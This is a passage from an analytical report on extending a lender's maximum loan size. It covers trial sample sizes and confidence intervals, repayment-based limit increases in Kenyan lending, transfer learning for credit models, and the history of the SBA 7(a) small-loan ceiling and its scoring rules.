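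The lender needs to fix in advance when it will judge the trial. Suppose the true PD is exactly the break-even 16.7%, and the lender will raise its maximum if fewer than 10% of trial borrowers default. The trial has about a 2% chance of passing by luck after 100 loans with known outcomes, and a 13% chance after 20. If the lender checks after every 20 loans and stops at the first good result, the chance is higher than 13%.

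### How many loans the trial needs

If the lender makes 100 trial loans at the full $40,000 and 8 borrowers default, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate is 4.1–15.0% by Wilson's method, or 3.5–15.2% by the more cautious exact method. Both intervals contain the tree ensemble's prediction of 8.3% and model 2's prediction of 13.6%, so $4 million of lending would not rule out either prediction.

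A firm decision rule wouldn't help much. If the lender accepts a default rate of 8.3% when it sees ten defaults or fewer, and 13.6% when it sees more, it will be wrong 21% of the time when the true rate is 8.3% and 18% of the time when it is 13.6%. It would need about 370 loans to bring both error rates down to 5%.

| Trial of $40,000 loans (illustrative) | 100 loans | 400 loans |
|---|---:|---:|
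| Defaults | 8 | 32 |
| 95% confidence interval (Wilson) | 4.1–15.0% | 5.7–11.1% |
| Total lent | $4 million | $16 million |
| Earned on repaid loans | $442,000 | $1,766,000 |
| Lost on defaults, LGD 60% | $192,000 | $768,000 |
| Lost on defaults, LGD 85% | $272,000 | $1,088,000 |
| Time to make the loans, at 10 a month | 10 months | 40 months |
| Time until the last loan ends | 46 months | 76 months |

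With 32 defaults in 400 loans, the interval excludes 13.6%. It took four times as many loans to halve the width.

Whether the lender needs that precision depends on its LGD. At an LGD of 60%, the break-even PD is 16.7%, which is above the entire 100-loan interval, so the smaller trial would be enough to justify lending. At 85%, the break-even PD is 12.4%, which is inside the 100-loan interval but above the 400-loan one. Only the loans that default provide evidence about LGD. If losses on individual defaults have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average LGD can be estimated to within about 25 points from 8 defaults and about 11 points from 32. The larger trial may therefore be more useful for estimating recoveries than for estimating PD.

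At a default rate of 8%, trials of 100 and 400 loans both make a profit. If 25% of the loans default and the lender loses 85% of the amount owed on each default, it loses an average of $4,900 per loan, or $490,000 on 100 loans and nearly $2 million on 400. The larger trial would lend $16 million, about a third of everything this lender has ever lent.

The delay may be the bigger obstacle. A full trial of 400 loans takes more than six years, by which time the economy and the lender's customers may both have changed. Lending faster shortens only the time spent making the loans, and it puts more money at risk before the first outcomes arrive. It also exposes every loan to the same economic conditions, so a trial that runs entirely in good years can't show how the loans would perform in a recession.

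These intervals assume that borrowers default independently. If the 400 loans come through 20 building contractors, 20 from each, and outcomes among customers of the same contractor have a modest correlation of 0.05, the trial provides about as much information as 205 independent loans. This is why there is a cap on each sales channel.

### Limits that grow with repayment

The lender could raise each customer's limit as they repay, instead of lending $40,000 to strangers. This costs less because borrowers who default do so on small loans. The lender also learns how each person has behaved as a customer, which no application form contains.

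Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe how lenders in Kenya raise limits with new evidence. Mwesigwa spent nine months among credit-scoring teams in Nairobi, and the study includes interviews with 30 people in lending, data science and regulation. One start-up, which the study calls Moonshot, went from only predicting whether someone would default to setting a limit for each borrower. If two people seem able to repay 20,000 shillings but one has worrying past behaviour, that person starts with less and can reach 20,000 later.

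Moonshot built its first model on the assumption that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would surely repay 500 shillings, about $4, but borrowers repaid only about 20% of the loans. A data scientist there explained that such people don't care about small penalties, often borrow from five or six lenders and decide whom to pay first. Repayment of a tiny loan can therefore depend on things that matter much less for a large one, so a failure to repay $4 is poor evidence that someone can't repay $400.

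A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank reported that customers had realised that heavy account use would raise their limit, which made the limit easy to manipulate. The bank added other factors to cap how much account activity alone could raise it. It now weights the credit bureau's score at 85% and its own at 15% in the final score, and checks affordability separately. Moonshot looks for suspicious patterns, such as one phone that has sent 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. Such checks can also penalise honest people, since many low-income Kenyans share a phone.

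The study is good evidence that lenders worry about gaming and change their systems in response. But it relies on practitioners' accounts and doesn't measure how often people defaulted after their limits rose.

The example lender can work out what it would cost a borrower to game the limit. Someone who repays a $5,000 loan and then a $10,000 loan on schedule pays about $3,700 in interest, and less if they repay early. If that record qualifies them for $40,000, it is a cheap way to get a loan they never intend to repay. A perfect history of small loans can't rule this out, because a borrower with this plan would repay the small loans too.

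Raising the limit more slowly makes the plan less attractive. If each repaid loan raises the limit by at most 50%, a customer who has repaid $10,000 must also repay loans of $15,000, $22,500 and $33,750 before borrowing $40,000. At 36 months each, that takes nine years. The lender could count a loan after 12 months of payments, but then the customer could get the next increase while still owing most of the last loan, so the lender has to keep the cap on total exposure.

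Even if nobody games the system, the customers who reach high limits are a selected group. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 new customers have a 3% chance of default on each loan and the other 300 have a 20% chance, for an average of 8.1%. After three loans, about 639 of the first group and 154 of the second have never defaulted, and the average for their next loan of the same size is 6.3%, although no customer has become more reliable. A lender that measures the default rate of these customers at $40,000 will learn only about people who have repaid three loans, so it should record a separate permitted range for them and still treat a new applicant for $40,000 as out of range.

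Kenyan lenders depend on this selection. A product lead at one bank told Mwesigwa that 20% to 30% of newly scored mass-market customers default, and that the rest become repeat customers whose payments cover the losses. This approach can work when the first loan is $4, but it would be ruinous if the first loan were $40,000.

### Borrowing evidence from other loans

Transfer learning could help a lender learn more from a small trial. The usual method is to train a neural network on a large source dataset, freeze most of its layers and retrain the rest on the few loans from the new market. The frozen layers keep general patterns, such as how income and existing debt combine, while the retrained layers adjust to the new borrowers.

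Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues (2022) tested this on LendingClub data in *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*. The source data was a sample of 100,000 loans for credit cards and debt consolidation, of which 21% went bad, and the target data was 13,794 small-business loans, of which 30% went bad. They compared the best transferred network with one trained only on small-business loans, using the Gini coefficient (twice the AUC minus 1) to measure how well each ranked loans.

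| Small-business loans available | Best Gini | Gain from transfer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewest | 0.301 | 10.7% |
| More | 0.287 | 4.7% |
| More still | 0.337 | 1.8% |
| All 13,794 | 0.351 | none |

Transfer helped most when the new market had little data, which is when a lender wants it. Even then the gain was modest, a 10.7% rise in the Gini that equals about 1.5 percentage points of AUC. A similar test of transfer from credit cards to car loans found a 2.5% gain. *Transfer Learning in Credit Risks*, an unfinished draft by Suryanto, Guan and Voumard, tested transfer from payday loans to instalment loans, which is closer to a jump in loan size. The Gini was 0.40 both with and without transfer.

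None of this shows that a model can transfer from small loans to large ones. The small-business and consumer loans came from the same platform and probably covered a similar range of amounts. Every transferred network also had some outcomes from the target market to retrain on, but the example lender has none at $40,000. A higher Gini, like a higher AUC, also doesn't mean the PDs are accurate.

Suryanto and colleagues also tried rescaling the source data to resemble the target before training. They divided each feature into ten groups by size and stretched each source group to fit the matching target group. Rescaling all features reduced the AUC for small-business loans by 0.123, and rescaling the best selection of features raised it by only 0.002. For another loan purpose, rescaling the loan amount and a few related features raised the AUC by 0.026.

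Rescaling the amount would be dangerous for the example lender. If its largest loans run from $9,000 to $10,000 and the target group runs from $36,000 to $40,000, a past loan of $9,500 becomes a loan of $38,000 with the same outcome. The software would then have a full set of apparent $38,000 loans with the default rate of $9,500 loans.

Other lenders' records are better evidence if they contain real loans of the right size, but even a large pool may have few comparable loans. A pool of 200,000 loans might include 6,000 above $30,000, of which 5,200 are secured by a car or house. If 500 of the remaining 800 have 60-month terms, the example lender is left with 300 comparable loans. It needs about 500 to measure a PD near 14% to within 3 points. The lender also has to check that the records include granted amounts and final outcomes, as it does with its own records.

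The lender can test the pooled data on loan sizes that its own records also cover. In its own $8,001–$9,000 band, 7.8% of borrowers defaulted (confidence interval 5.5–10.8%). If a model built on the pool predicts an average of 4% for the same borrowers, either the pool's customers repay better or its members define default differently. The lender shouldn't trust that model at $40,000 until it knows which explanation is right. A good match at $9,000 is encouraging but doesn't prove that the two groups would also repay alike at $40,000.

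According to Suryanto and colleagues, lenders entering a new market usually start with rules written by experts, lend on those rules until they have enough outcomes, and then train a model and compare it with the rules. A consultant in the Kenyan study described the first stage as guesswork, "but expert guesswork". Borrowed data can improve the guess, but the lender still needs its own trial loans to test it.

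### Small-business scoring and the SBA's ceiling

Banks scored consumer loans for decades before they scored business loans. In the 1990s Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO scores, built a small-business score from pooled bank records. Loretta Mester's *What's the Point of Credit Scoring?* (1997) describes a sample of more than 5,000 applications from 17 US banks. Pooling gave the banks a model that few of them could have built alone, but the sample only covered loans of up to $250,000.

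In *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (2005), Allen Berger, Scott Frame and Nathan Miller found that, for loans under $100,000, banks that used credit scoring lent more, charged higher prices on average and took more risk. They interpreted this as lending to marginal borrowers who would otherwise have received no credit. The effects were different for loans between $100,000 and $250,000, so the results for smaller loans did not hold even for the next size up. The effects also changed as banks gained experience with scoring.

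The US Small Business Administration (SBA) later screened loans with a score derived from that one. Its 7(a) programme guarantees loans that private lenders make to small businesses unable to borrow elsewhere. Loans up to a set limit count as 7(a) Small Loans and get a simpler review, and SBA has changed that limit twice.

| Date | Ceiling | Role of the FICO business score |
|---|---:|---|
| Before May 2023 | $350,000 | SBA used it to screen applications |
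| 2023 | $500,000 | A score of at least 155 was one of four ways to qualify |
| June 2025 | $350,000 | SBA raised the minimum to 165 |
| March 2026 | $350,000 | SBA no longer provides or uses it |

The 2023 change extended the score to larger loans. It also let lenders qualify a loan of up to $500,000 through a cash-flow analysis, a nine-point review or the methods they used for their own loans of similar size, according to SBA's *Business Loan Program Improvements* (2023). SBA also relaxed its rules on collateral, tax records and how much of their own money owners had to put in.

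The reversal was just as broad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rulebook that lowered the ceiling and raised the minimum score also changed the rules on collateral, owners' contributions, insurance, citizenship and checks on whether the owners could fund the business themselves.

Then SBA dropped the score. Under SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), lenders must analyse the applicant's credit history and show that its operating cash flow is at least 1.10 times its debt payments, including those on the new loan. They may still use their own scoring models if their regulator permits it and the models don't rely only on consumer scores. Loans above $350,000 follow the standard track, including smaller loans that the lender later increases past that amount. SBA did not claim in the notice that the score had predicted defaults badly.

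The cash-flow test has an advantage over a score for large loans because larger payments lower the ratio. But a ratio of 1.10 leaves little room for error at any loan size. A business that just meets this ratio can't cover its payments if its cash flow drops by more than about 9%.

It is unclear whether the higher ceiling caused more defaults. SBA (2025) blamed the looser rules for a surge in defaults and for a negative cash flow of about $397 million in 2024. That figure also reflects the previous administration's decision to remove lender fees, which pay for defaults. NAGGL, the lenders' trade association, called the programme strong in *A Letter from the CEO Ahead of Senate Examination*, citing a charge-off rate of 0.56% for fiscal 2024. That rate covers only debt already written off, so it can stay low while defaults rise.

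*SBA Defaults Analysis* (2025), by Lumos Data, a company that sells credit models to lenders, puts the annual default rate at 1.7% in 2022, 2.8% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024. Loans from fiscal 2018 and 2019, made years before the ceiling changed, had the highest default rate in 2024, at 5.3%. Lumos attributes the rise partly to higher interest rates and to pandemic aid that had postponed defaults. It also concludes that the rule changes led to riskier lending, but this depends largely on its own model's predictions. The actual first-year default rate for loans made in fiscal 2024 was about the same as for earlier loans.

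Sims (2025), in *Testimony of Itzel Sims*, told the Senate that SBA had also licensed new nonbank lenders while it loosened its underwriting. By 2024, 8.1% of the loans nonbanks made in 2023 were in default, more than double the rate for banks. Sims spoke for a bankers' association, whose members compete with nonbanks, but the figures came from Lumos.

Default rates vary unevenly with loan size. Lumos reports that smaller loans are generally riskier, but among established businesses, loans below $25,000 defaulted less often than those between $25,000 and $350,000. The early default rate for loans between $500,000 and $1 million has since risen, from 0.56% in 2025 to 1.41% in 2026, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *SBA Chief Loeffler Pushes Congress to Double the $5 Million Loan Cap*. Those loans were above the ceiling throughout, so the ceiling can't explain the increase.

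None of these figures isolates loans between $350,000 and $500,000, the only ones that the change in the ceiling moved from one track to the other. Even if SBA published a rate for those loans, comparing the rates before and after would combine the ceiling's effect with those of all the other changes, including a shift in the mix of borrowers. According to Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday*, there were 30% fewer 7(a) loans in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of a government shutdown, and the average loan was 12% larger.

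The case also can't show how the score performs outside its training range, because the ceiling was a policy limit and SBA's notices don't give the largest loan in the training data for the version the agency used.

SBA could have learned much more by raising the ceiling for a random half of its lenders, changing no other rules, and comparing loans of $350,000 to $500,000 between the two halves. Even so, $500,000 is only 43% above $350,000, while the applicant in the example wants four times the lender's maximum.
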